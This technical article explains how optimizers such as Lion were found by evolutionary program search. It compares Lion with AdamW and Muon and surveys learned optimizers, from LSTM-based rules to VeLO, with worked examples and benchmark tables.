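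Chen and colleagues also report that evolution clearly beat a random search with four times the compute. This is weaker evidence about stepping stones than Real and colleagues' comparison, because the evolving population started from AdamW while the random programs started from nothing. Evolution also beat a second baseline that had four times the compute and started from AdamW but could change only its constants, so at least part of the gain came from changing the program's structure.

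### When no intermediate step helps

The clearest test of stepping stones comes from a study of evolution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how a function called EQU could evolve in Avida, a system where small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions, each chosen from 26, which amounts to about 89 bits.

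When programs also earned processing time for eight simpler logic functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions made little difference, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. No particular simpler function had to be rewarded, but when only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it.

In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. So evolution can cross a dip in fitness like the one in the linear example, at least when the dip is short.

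However, people designed the rewards in this experiment and made them larger for harder functions. A search for learning algorithms has some graded reward without anyone designing it, because a program that learns badly usually still predicts better than one that doesn't learn at all.

Partial credit speeds up a search only if programs with higher scores also tend to be fewer mutations away from a solution. Langdon and Poli studied a test problem in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food and earns a point for every piece the ant eats. They showed that the published results of genetic programming, hill climbing and a related method on this problem were not much better than random search.

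### Levin's universal search

Levin search can work without partial credit, but it takes a calculable amount of extra time. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the method with two algorithms, where it is unclear which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all possible programs, giving each program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the time.

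In practice it works in rounds, as in the pseudocode of *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017):

1. Choose a time budget T.
2. Run every program of length l for up to T × 2^(−l) steps and check whether it has solved the problem.
3. If none has, double T and start again.

A program that is l bits long and solves the problem in t steps gets enough time once T reaches 2^l × t. The repeated rounds add at most a factor of about four. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound without this small factor as

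T_U ≤ 2^l × T_A

where T_U is the time for the universal search and T_A the time that the best program A, of length l, needs by itself. If a learning rule is 60 bits long and needs 1,000 training steps to prove itself, the bound comes to about 10²¹ steps. At the speed of AutoML-Zero's simpler experiments, 10,000 cores would need about 1,600 years.

Levin search is optimal in that no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor as problems get larger. The constant depends on the length of the best program, not on the size of the problem, but it can be so large that the guarantee has no practical use. Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* avoids the large factor by also searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. According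 to Schmidhuber, the factor drops below 5, but the proof search adds a fixed delay that may itself be enormous.

The method also assumes solutions "whose validity can be quickly tested" (*The New AI*), but checking a learning rule means training a model with it, and the result is noisy. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to noisy tests by running each candidate several times and counting the time for those runs as part of the search effort. Even then, the guarantee covers only the test, so a rule that beats AdamW on the proxy tasks passes whether or not it works on anything larger.

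The bound limits how long Levin search can take, but finding a 60-bit rule need not take 2⁶⁰ attempts, because a method that uses partial scores may be much faster. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, argues that even the constant may not need to be large. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they can prove theorems, so Levin suspects that they contain a fairly efficient general method for guessing. Whether such a method exists is an open mathematical question. Keeping the constant small is difficult because every wasted bit in the language doubles the search time.

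### Making the search shorter with experience

Schmidhuber's versions of Levin search are designed to shorten solutions, measured in bits, by learning from earlier problems. Basic Levin search can use any probability distribution over programs, and it counts a program with probability P as log₂(1/P) bits long. An early version, adaptive Levin search, raises the probability of programs that have solved a problem. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) spends half its time on programs that extend its latest successful one and half on new programs. Its programs can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

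Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Only a complete solution counted, so partial progress on the puzzle could not guide the search. Without earlier training, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier problem, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which also has a short recursive solution. After four days and 94 billion partial programs in total, OOPS had solved both problems for every size up to 30.

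The final Hanoi program has ten instructions, and the first three make the instructions of the earlier solution more likely. This gave the program a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or 33 bits. Without the earlier solution, the essential part had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 44 bits. The earlier solution therefore saved 11 bits, and Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1,000. Achille and Soatto prove a general form of this result, in which the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information shared by past data and the solution.

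People can save more bits than that by choosing the language. Schmidhuber calculates that the Hanoi solution would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ if the language had included only the 7 instructions the solution needs, instead of all 73. That is 20 bits, a saving of 24, which is more than twice the 11 bits the system gained from experience. Some of those 11 bits also came from a person, because Schmidhuber had chosen the easier problem to teach the system about recursion.

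### How many programs did AutoML-Zero try?

Real and colleagues don't give a total for their largest experiment, but their other figures allow an estimate. Each run lasted five days, which at the speeds given earlier puts the total for its 10,000 processes between these two figures:

10,000 × 2,000 × 432,000 seconds ≈ 9 × 10¹²

10,000 × 10,000 × 432,000 seconds ≈ 4 × 10¹³

A single run therefore went through roughly 10¹³ candidates, and the 20 runs together through a few hundred trillion.

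The paper's supplement allows a rough check of the stated speed. In a simplified experiment with 16 features, each process ran 100 billion training steps in about 12 hours, or 2.3 million per second. In the main experiment, fully training one program took between 800 and 80,000 steps, depending on the number of tasks and passes over the data. At the same speed, a process could train between 29 and 2,900 programs per second. The duplicate cache and the hurdles together made the search up to 20 times as fast. With the full speedup, the range becomes 580 to 58,000 programs per second, which includes the stated speed.

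The estimate is still more likely to be too high than too low. A third of the processes worked with 256 features, and they must have been much slower because a matrix then has 256 times as many entries as with 16 features. The total also includes duplicates and programs that the hurdles stopped early. Probably closer to 10¹² programs per run went through full training.

A blind search with 10¹³ attempts can expect to find a program as rare as about 1 in 2⁴³, or 43 bits, which is only slightly beyond the 40 bits of the hardest trivial tasks. The best evolved program has more than a dozen working instructions in Predict and Learn. Each uses one of 58 operations, so specifying the operations alone takes over 70 bits. Many variants would have worked equally well, so programs this good are more common than 1 in 2⁷⁰, but nobody has measured how much more common.

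## How was the Lion optimizer found, and how good is it?

AutoML-Zero could test trillions of candidates because training one took less than a millisecond. Even a small version of a modern network takes minutes to train, so a search for optimizers that work on such networks can test far fewer candidates. It therefore needs a smaller search space or a better starting point.

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, chose a smaller space. Their rules are expression trees built from groups of five choices. Each group picks two quantities, a₁ and a₂, a function to apply to each, and an operation b that combines the results:

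Δw = η × b(u₁(a₁), u₂(a₂))

A rule has at most four groups, and later groups can use the results of earlier ones. This gave between a million and 100 billion possible rules, depending on which quantities and functions were available. A recurrent network generated the rules, and each rule was used to train a small image network for five passes over CIFAR-10. Reinforcement learning then made the recurrent network more likely to repeat choices that had led to high accuracy. A search usually finished within a day on 100 ordinary processors.

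The two finds that Bello and colleagues put forward, PowerSign and AddSign, check whether the current gradient g has the same sign as its running average m. PowerSign is

Δw = η × e^(sign(g) × sign(m)) × g

It multiplies the gradient by 2.72 when the signs agree and by 0.37 when they don't. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the new rules raised the accuracy of a compact network by up to 0.4%.

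This search could not have produced Lion, because the running averages it used had fixed decay rates (0.9 for m) and no rule could change how they were computed. Lion keeps a slower average and mixes it with the current gradient in a different proportion. The closest rule the search could express was sign(m), which later proved worse than AdamW.

### Starting from AdamW

Chen and colleagues searched over ordinary programs of any length, built from 45 mathematical functions. Each program takes the weights, the gradient and the learning rate, and returns a change to the weights. It can also keep two variables from one step to the next, which start at zero. AdamW needs exactly two, so no program in this space can use more memory than AdamW. Unlike in the 2017 search, a program can update these variables in any way.

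The search used regularized evolution, starting from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, with a tournament size of two. Results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers ran five searches from AdamW and then started another round from the best program. The second round improved on the first, which had stalled. Adding loops, conditions and new function definitions to the language did not help.

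Before training anything, the system checked each program by "abstract execution", which runs the program on labels instead of numbers. Each input has a label, and each function combines the labels of its arguments into a new one. This takes almost no time. It catches programs that would crash, for instance because two arrays have incompatible shapes, and the system then mutates the parent again until the child is valid. Without this filter, the search filled up with invalid programs and made no progress. Abstract execution also detects duplicates, since two programs with the same final label compute their output in the same way, and it marks statements that do not affect the output so the system can skip them.

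One search used 100 TPU v2 chips, an early generation of Google's machine learning processors, for about 72 hours. Each candidate took up to 20 minutes to train on one chip, which allows for about 21,600 trainings. This is consistent with the 20,000 to 30,000 programs reportedly run per search, out of 200,000 to 300,000 generated. The duplicate check accounts for most of the difference. The whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days, equivalent to ten such searches, which would generate only a few million candidates in total.

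### Programs that stop improving on larger tasks

The proxy tasks used smaller models, less data and fewer steps than the target tasks, which could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips. Chen and colleagues tested the best programs from each search on a task about 500 times the size of the proxy to see how well they worked at larger scale. Scores on the two tasks rose together at first, but then meta-overfitting set in and the score on the larger task began to fall.

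Meta-overfitting began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. Half of 50 runs meta-overfitted early, but some lasted much longer, and those tended to find programs that did better on the larger task. A search therefore can't simply run until the proxy score stops rising, and the program with the highest proxy score may be a poor choice.

The researchers dealt with this through funnel selection. They tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, and only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger. This saved compute because most candidates dropped out at the smaller task. The largest target tasks were still at least 100 times larger again, and only the final experiments could show whether a program would work at that scale.

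Chen and colleagues chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its performance. Their searches also found rules with better regularization and rules resembling AdaGrad and AdaBelief, two optimizers designed by people.

### From the evolved program to Lion

The program that passed the selection funnel is shown below, with statements that had no effect removed and variables renamed to match the formulas that follow. The function interp(x, y, a) returns (1 − a)x + ay.

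```
def train(w, g, c, m, lr):
    g = clip(g, lr)
    g = arcsin(g)
    c = interp(g, m, 0.899)
    c2 = c * c
    m = interp(g, c, 1.109)
    size = sqrt(c2)
    update = c / size
    decay = w * 0.4602
    update = update + decay
    lr = lr * 0.0002
    c = cosh(update)
    update = update * lr
    return update, c, m
```

Three of the twelve statements before the return were easy to remove. The cosh line stores a value in c, but the next step overwrites c before anything reads it. Removing clip and arcsin did not affect the quality of the results. The other nine statements each have a counterpart in the nine-statement AdamW program from which evolution started, and differ mainly in the variables they use. AdamW divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients. The evolved program instead squares c, takes the square root and divides c by the result. This divides c by its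 own absolute value, leaving only its sign, so a single sign function can replace the three statements.

The two interpolations take more work to simplify. The first mixes the gradient with the stored average m:

c = 0.101g + 0.899m

The second has a factor above 1, so it goes past c, away from the gradient:

new m = −0.109g + 1.109c

Putting the first into the second gives

new m = (−0.109 + 1.109 × 0.101)g + (1.109 × 0.899)m ≈ 0.003g + 0.997m

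This is an ordinary running average whose decay rate is the product of the two constants. The program therefore does not need to store c between steps, so Lion stores only one variable instead of AdamW's two.

Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 before combining them, which gives a decay rate of 0.99. The published rule therefore averages over about 100 steps, less than a third of the roughly 330 covered by the evolved program's rate of 0.997. The exact value may not matter much, because they lowered the rate again for their language models, to 0.98, and found that lower values made training more stable.

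With η for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay, Lion is

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

where β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The name is short for "evolved sign momentum".

### One update beside AdamW's

Suppose that late in training the gradient for one weight has been noisy, with a typical size of 1 and an average of 0.1. Both optimizers then have m = 0.1, and AdamW also has v = 1. The next gradient is −2. Leaving out weight decay, the two optimizers compute

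AdamW: m = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.11, v = 1.003, m / √v = −0.11

Lion: c = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.11, sign(c) = −1

Lion's step is nine times as large as AdamW's before the learning rate is applied, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. In one image experiment, Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for AdamW and 0.0001 for Lion. At those rates, AdamW raises the weight by 0.00011 and Lion by 0.0001. They also multiplied λ by ten for Lion to keep the weight decay equally strong.

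Now suppose the next gradient is 0. AdamW's average is still negative, so it raises the weight by another 0.0001. Lion's stored average fell only to 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.079, which is still positive, so Lion lowers the weight by 0.0001 and undoes its previous step. In Lion, the newest gradient counts about 11 times as much as the one before it, and the influence of older gradients fades slowly. One unusual gradient can therefore reverse a single step without changing the long-term direction.

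The two decay rates are essential. Chen and colleagues compared Lion with versions that use one average for both purposes, and with the two rules from the 2017 search. They used each to train vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

| Update rule | ImageNet accuracy, 22 million parameters | ImageNet accuracy, 87 million parameters |
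|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| PowerSign | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 77.37% | 78.50% |
| Sign of one average, decay 0.9 | 78.23% | 79.54% |
| Sign of one average, decay 0.99 | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |

Taking the sign alone made AdamW worse, but adding the second decay rate made it better than the original. PowerSign and AddSign came last, although they had done well in their original tests on other networks.

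### What Lion achieved in its first tests

Chen and colleagues tested Lion on images, text and combinations of the two, and tuned each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay. Where AdamW needed too much memory, they compared Lion with Adafactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory.

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | 75.48% | 77.44% |
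| The same with strong data augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network, ImageNet | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, zero-shot ImageNet | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Language model, 7.5 billion parameters, 3 generation tasks | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| The same model, 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

BASIC-L, which learns to match images with descriptions, reached 88.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points above the previous best result. Zero-shot means that it classified the photographs without training on their labels. For models that generate images, Lion reached AdamW's final quality with 2.3 times fewer steps. Lion stores one average instead of two, which allowed ViT-B/16 to train on 8 chips instead of 16, and each step was usually 2 to 15% faster. Google adopted Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

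The language results were weaker. On two smaller collections of text, Lion matched AdamW in as few as half the steps. But when the researchers trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words), Lion and Adafactor predicted text equally well throughout training. The small gains in the table come from tests of what the finished models could do, and Chen and colleagues say prediction quality is arguably the more reliable measure.

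They also concede that Lion's lead shrinks with strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, and nearly disappears on convolutional networks. The lead also depends on batch size. ViT-B/16 did best with batches of 256 images under AdamW and 4,096 under Lion. Lion led by 2.5 points at 32,000 images per batch, but they expect no advantage with fewer than 64. Lion probably does worse with small batches because it uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so a small error near zero can reverse a full-size step.

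### A limit on the size of the weights

Lion came from a search that only measured results, whereas people usually design optimizers with some theory in mind. Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ.

A rearrangement of the update shows where the limit comes from:

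w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(c)/λ)

The last factor is always either 1/λ or −1/λ for each weight. Together, these values are a corner of the box of allowed weights, and each step moves the weights a small fraction, ηλ, of the way to that corner, so weights inside the box cannot leave it. For weights outside, UT Austin's *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* proves that each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. In one experiment by Lizhang Chen and colleagues, with λ = 10, all the weights of an image network were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

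Staying in the box does not guarantee that the loss goes down, so they also defined a quantity to prove that it does. This quantity combines the loss with the stored momentum, somewhat like the total energy of a ball rolling with friction. In an idealized version of Lion with infinitely small steps, it can only fall until the weights settle. Sfyraki and Wang later showed in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) that Lion is a case of the stochastic Frank–Wolfe method, an established way to minimize a function inside a limited region.

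A tight limit on the size of the weights can exclude those with the lowest training loss, which sometimes helps a model on new data. This may partly explain why ViT-B/16 had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was 2 points more accurate on new images. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" gives a different explanation, that taking the sign adds noise to the updates and so discourages overfitting. The limit can't explain much about the paper's largest language model, because λ was 0.01 and weights could grow to 100.

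Theory also gives no reason to expect Lion to be faster than older methods. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion's guaranteed convergence rate, measured in the number of steps, matches that of plain stochastic gradient descent. Such guarantees cover the worst case, so Lion could still be faster in practice, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Lion against well-tuned competitors

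Many optimizers have looked better than AdamW in the papers that introduced them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that weak baselines were often the reason. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer compared with the original recipe could therefore seem to double the speed of training even if it were no faster than AdamW with the better learning rate.

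They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeatedly, until no change helped. They extrapolated from these results to the largest model. Sharing settings between optimizers would have been unfair, since Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. They compared the models only at the end of training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

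Wen and colleagues measured each optimizer's speedup, the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number that optimizer needs. Every optimizer that treats each weight separately, including Lion, performed close to AdamW, with average speedups below 1.2. This agrees with the original finding that Lion made no difference to how well large language models predict text. Wen and colleagues did not test the image results. Lion uses half as much optimizer memory as AdamW, which can be a reason to choose it when the two are equally fast.

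The optimizers that did clearly better, of which Muon is the best known, treat each weight matrix as a whole. They reached speedups of up to 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

### What Muon does differently

Keller Jordan and others introduced Muon in 2024. Like Lion, it keeps a running average of the gradient and discards information about size, but it does so for the directions of a matrix instead of its individual entries. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. Muon sets all of them to about 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. Take an averaged gradient of

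```
3  2
2  3
```

Its singular values are 5 and 1. All four entries are positive, so Lion's sign function turns each of them into 1. The resulting matrix has singular values 2 and 0, which means that the weaker direction is lost. Muon's result is

```
1  0
0  1
```

with both singular values equal to 1, so the weaker direction gets as large a step as the stronger one.

Muon approximates this operation with matrix multiplications. It scales the matrix down and then, in the version that Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested, applies this formula five times:

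X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

For example, singular values of 0.8 and 0.1 become 1.12 and 0.71, which are only roughly equal but good enough for training. AdamW usually still handles the parameters for which equalizing singular values makes little sense, such as biases.

The search that found Lion was unlikely to find Muon, which came out of research that began with Shampoo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order methods such as Shampoo. Yet the theory developed for Lion also covers Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2026) shows that, with weight decay, Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, just as Lion limits the largest weight.

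Researchers still dispute how much Muon gains over AdamW. The speedup of 1.1 is well below the twofold advantage reported for some large training runs. Wen and colleagues attribute many such claims to weak baselines, and they point out that an earlier study of Muon covered only training runs that were short relative to model size. But it may be possible to keep Muon's advantage from shrinking as models grow. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With this change, Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters was 20 to 30% instead of about 10%.

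Counting tokens also ignores the time that Muon's extra arithmetic takes. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on two very small language models and two small image models. Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 pairs of runs when both optimizers were given the same data. When they were given the same time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time. The comparison used Muon's basic reference code on a single processor, and better implementations reduce this overhead to less than 10%. Several large language models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, were trained with variants of Muon.

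### Combining Lion with Muon

Two optimizers from 2026 combine Muon's treatment of matrices with Lion's sign step, which takes little compute. For every update, *OLion* (Wang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) mixes the gradient with a stored average as Lion does, evens out the singular values as Muon does, and then takes the sign of each entry. In pretraining runs with up to 7 billion parameters, loss fell faster with OLion than with AdamW, Lion or Muon. However, Wang and colleagues mostly used default settings for the other optimizers, which can be misleading, as shown in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues.

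*LionMuon* (Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues, 2026) alternates between Lion and Muon, taking a Muon step every two or five steps and Lion steps in between. Both use the same stored average. On a language model with 124 million parameters, with all the optimizers tuned, LionMuon reached a lower loss than Muon, AdamW or Lion. On four processors with a slow connection, it matched Muon's final loss in a third less time, because Lion's steps need no extra communication.

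These experiments also include some of the better independent results for Lion. In the four-processor test, plain Lion finished slightly ahead of Muon, but only with a learning rate a third of the one used in shorter runs, and each optimizer was run just once. On a model with 355 million parameters, Lion finished between Muon and AdamW. Bolatov and colleagues copied all the settings for that test from the smaller model, so AdamW may have done worse than it would have with its own settings. They also report that Lion was clearly worse than AdamW for biases and similar parameters, which they trained with AdamW.

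They tested separately how much Lion's two decay rates contribute. Alternating Muon with a simpler sign rule that uses a single average closed about two thirds of the gap between Muon and the best result. Adding the second decay rate, the part of Lion that the 2017 search could not have produced, closed the rest.

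## Can a neural network be trained to act as the optimizer?

A search for programs like Lion proceeds in discrete steps because it can only swap one instruction for another. A learned optimizer is a neural network whose weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the outer loop can improve the update rule gradually by following a gradient. Andrychowicz and colleagues built one in 2016, and most later learned optimizers use the same approach.

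### One small network for every parameter

Their optimizer is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. At each step it reads the gradient g of one parameter w, together with its own memory h of that parameter's earlier gradients, and outputs a change u:

(u, h) ← m(g, h, φ)

w ← w + u

Here m is the network and φ stands for its weights. Every parameter of the model goes through the same network with the same φ, but each has its own memory h. A model with a million parameters needs a million memories, but the optimizer stays the same size, so an optimizer trained on one model can run on a model of any size. Adam has the same structure, with one formula and separate running averages for each parameter.

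The outer loop looks for the φ that minimizes

L(φ) = average over problems f of [f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)]

where w_t stands for the model's parameters after t steps with the rule φ. This is the two-level objective from the first section, except that it counts the loss after every step. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that if only the final loss counted, only the last step would provide information for training the optimizer.

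On small problems like those it had trained on, the LSTM beat Adam and three other standard optimizers, all with tuned learning rates. One version learned from 100-step runs on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a single layer of 20 hidden units. It still beat the other optimizers when the researchers extended the runs to 200 steps, increased the hidden units to 40, or added a second hidden layer. But it no longer worked well when they replaced the hidden units' sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, with ReLU. A convolutional network also needed two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and one for the rest.

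### Backpropagation through a training run

Each step of a training run computes new parameters from the previous ones, so backpropagation can run through the steps as if they were layers of a very deep network, giving the gradient of the loss with respect to φ. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer this way, backpropagating through 20 steps at a time. To avoid computing second derivatives, they treated each gradient g as a fixed input, even though g depends on φ through the parameters.

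This method becomes unstable in long runs. The simplest case is a rule with one adjustable number, the learning rate η of gradient descent. Suppose the loss is ½w² and w starts at 1. Each step multiplies w by 1 − η, so the loss after T steps is ½(1 − η)^(2T), and its derivative with respect to η is

−T(1 − η)^(2T − 1)

With η = 2.1, each step multiplies w by −1.1. The derivative is about 61 after 10 steps and 17 billion after 100. A value of 2.1 is easy to avoid in this problem, but the loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, so the same rule can be stable in one direction and unstable in another. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the general formula, in which a product of matrices, one per step, replaces the power of 1 − η. The paper reports that the derivative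 also grew exponentially in a variety of practical settings.

Even an accurate derivative may be of little use. Metz and colleagues used momentum to minimize a loss with two valleys, (w − 4)(w − 3)w², starting from w = −1.2. With low momentum, w settles in the first valley, at 0. With slightly more, it continues to the deeper valley near 3.5, where the loss is about 3 lower. As the runs get longer, the final loss as a function of the momentum turns into a series of near-vertical cliffs, and the slope at any one point no longer indicates which way to change the momentum. Real networks behave similarly. When the researchers trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, varying the learning rate only between 0.1469 and 0.1484 produced drastically different models.

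Short pieces avoid the explosion but introduce a bias, because they reward a rule only for what it achieves within a few steps. Metz and colleagues showed this by tuning Adam's learning rate over runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. With very short pieces, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the results worse. The summed gradients from the pieces tended to point opposite to the true gradient.

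### Evolution strategies

The alternative is to treat the training run as a black box. Evolution strategies, despite the name, keep no population from one generation to the next. They nudge φ at random, train a model with each nudged version, and estimate the gradient from the results. With nudges in opposite pairs, +ε and −ε, the estimate is the average over all pairs of

ε × (L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) / 2σ²

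where σ is the typical size of a nudge.

The straight line from the first section can serve as an example. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 left a loss of 3.98. Raising the rate by 0.01 leaves 2.47, and lowering it by 0.01 leaves 5.92. With σ = 0.01, this pair gives

0.01 × (2.47 − 5.92) / 0.0002 ≈ −173

which is the correct slope, so the rate should go up. A learned optimizer has hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one. Each nudge changes all of them at once, and only the average over many pairs shows which changes helped.

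This method doesn't have to store the steps of the run, and many processors can test nudges at the same time. It also smooths out the cliffs, because it estimates the slope of the average loss around φ instead of the slope at one point. However, its estimates are noisy, and the noise gets worse as φ gets longer. In one training experiment by Metz and colleagues, the variance of a gradient from backpropagation was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of one from evolution strategies early on, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time. The resulting optimizer, a network with about 1,000 weights, trained small convolutional networks faster than tuned Adam in actual time, not only in steps. To their knowledge, it was the first learned optimizer to do so, although only on the type of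 network it had trained on.

Plain evolution strategies still need complete training runs for each update of φ. Splitting the runs into shorter segments brings back the bias. Each segment starts with new random perturbations of φ, so the estimate leaves out how earlier perturbations changed the model and, through it, the later losses.

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) solved this by keeping a running total of the nudges for each copy of the model. Suppose one of the rule's numbers gets a nudge of +0.1 in the first piece and −0.3 in the second. The ordinary method multiplies the second piece's loss by −0.3, while the persistent method multiplies it by the total so far, −0.2, because the first nudge also contributed to that loss. Vicol and colleagues prove that this removes the bias for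 the smoothed loss. A run of 2,000 steps split into pieces of 50 then allows 40 updates of φ instead of one.

The running total makes the estimate noisier as the number of pieces grows. A sum of 500 independent nudges is typically about 22 times as large as a single one. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) reports an experiment with runs of 5,000 steps, split into 500 pieces of 10 steps each. The persistent method gave poor results because of this noise, and the ordinary method with short pieces failed because of its bias.

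### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to train one optimizer that would work on almost any network without tuning, which they called VeLO (short for "versatile learned optimizer").

VeLO uses two levels of neural networks. The lower network computes the change to each parameter. It has only two hidden layers of four units each because it runs once per parameter at every training step. The upper network, an LSTM with 512 units, can be much larger because it runs only once per tensor (an array of parameters, such as one layer's weight matrix) at each step. It takes as input summary statistics of the tensor's values and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of training completed, and it outputs the weights of the lower network. Each tensor therefore gets its own update rule, which can change during training.

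No large collection of training problems existed, so the researchers wrote a generator that randomly combined model types, datasets, loss functions and sizes. The models ranged from simple image networks to transformers and even other learned optimizers. The outer loop used plain evolution strategies on complete training runs to minimize the final loss. It ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs around the world. It used about 4,000 TPU-months in total, roughly 40 times as much as the Lion project, although the chips may have differed. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

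Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks of their own, with models that take less than an hour to train on one chip. To reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than 4 times as many steps on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as many on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more flexible Adam variant.

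VeLO also learned a step-size schedule similar to the learning-rate schedules people use, though nobody programmed it to. Its steps start small, grow, and shrink again towards the end of training, and the loss often falls sharply just before the planned end. Its step sizes also differed by up to six orders of magnitude between the tensors of one model, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison.

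The 83 tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on, and Metz and colleagues reported weaknesses elsewhere. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. It was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, even with batches four times as large. Its results got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained for. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

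### An independent test

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, a public benchmark for training algorithms: classifying photographs (ImageNet), reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), predicting molecular properties (OGBG) and predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo). They compared it with Adam, two Adam variants and two forms of momentum, all with default settings. For each workload, they set a target based on what the best optimizer had reached after 75% of the allowed time, then measured how long each optimizer took to reach it.

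| Measure | VeLO | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, ImageNet | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Validation loss, ImageNet | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Training loss, OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |
| Validation loss, OGBG | 0.0522 | 0.0515 |
| Training targets reached in time | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Validation targets reached in time | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Speed score, training (1 is best) | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Speed score, validation (1 is best) | 0.71 | 0.24 |

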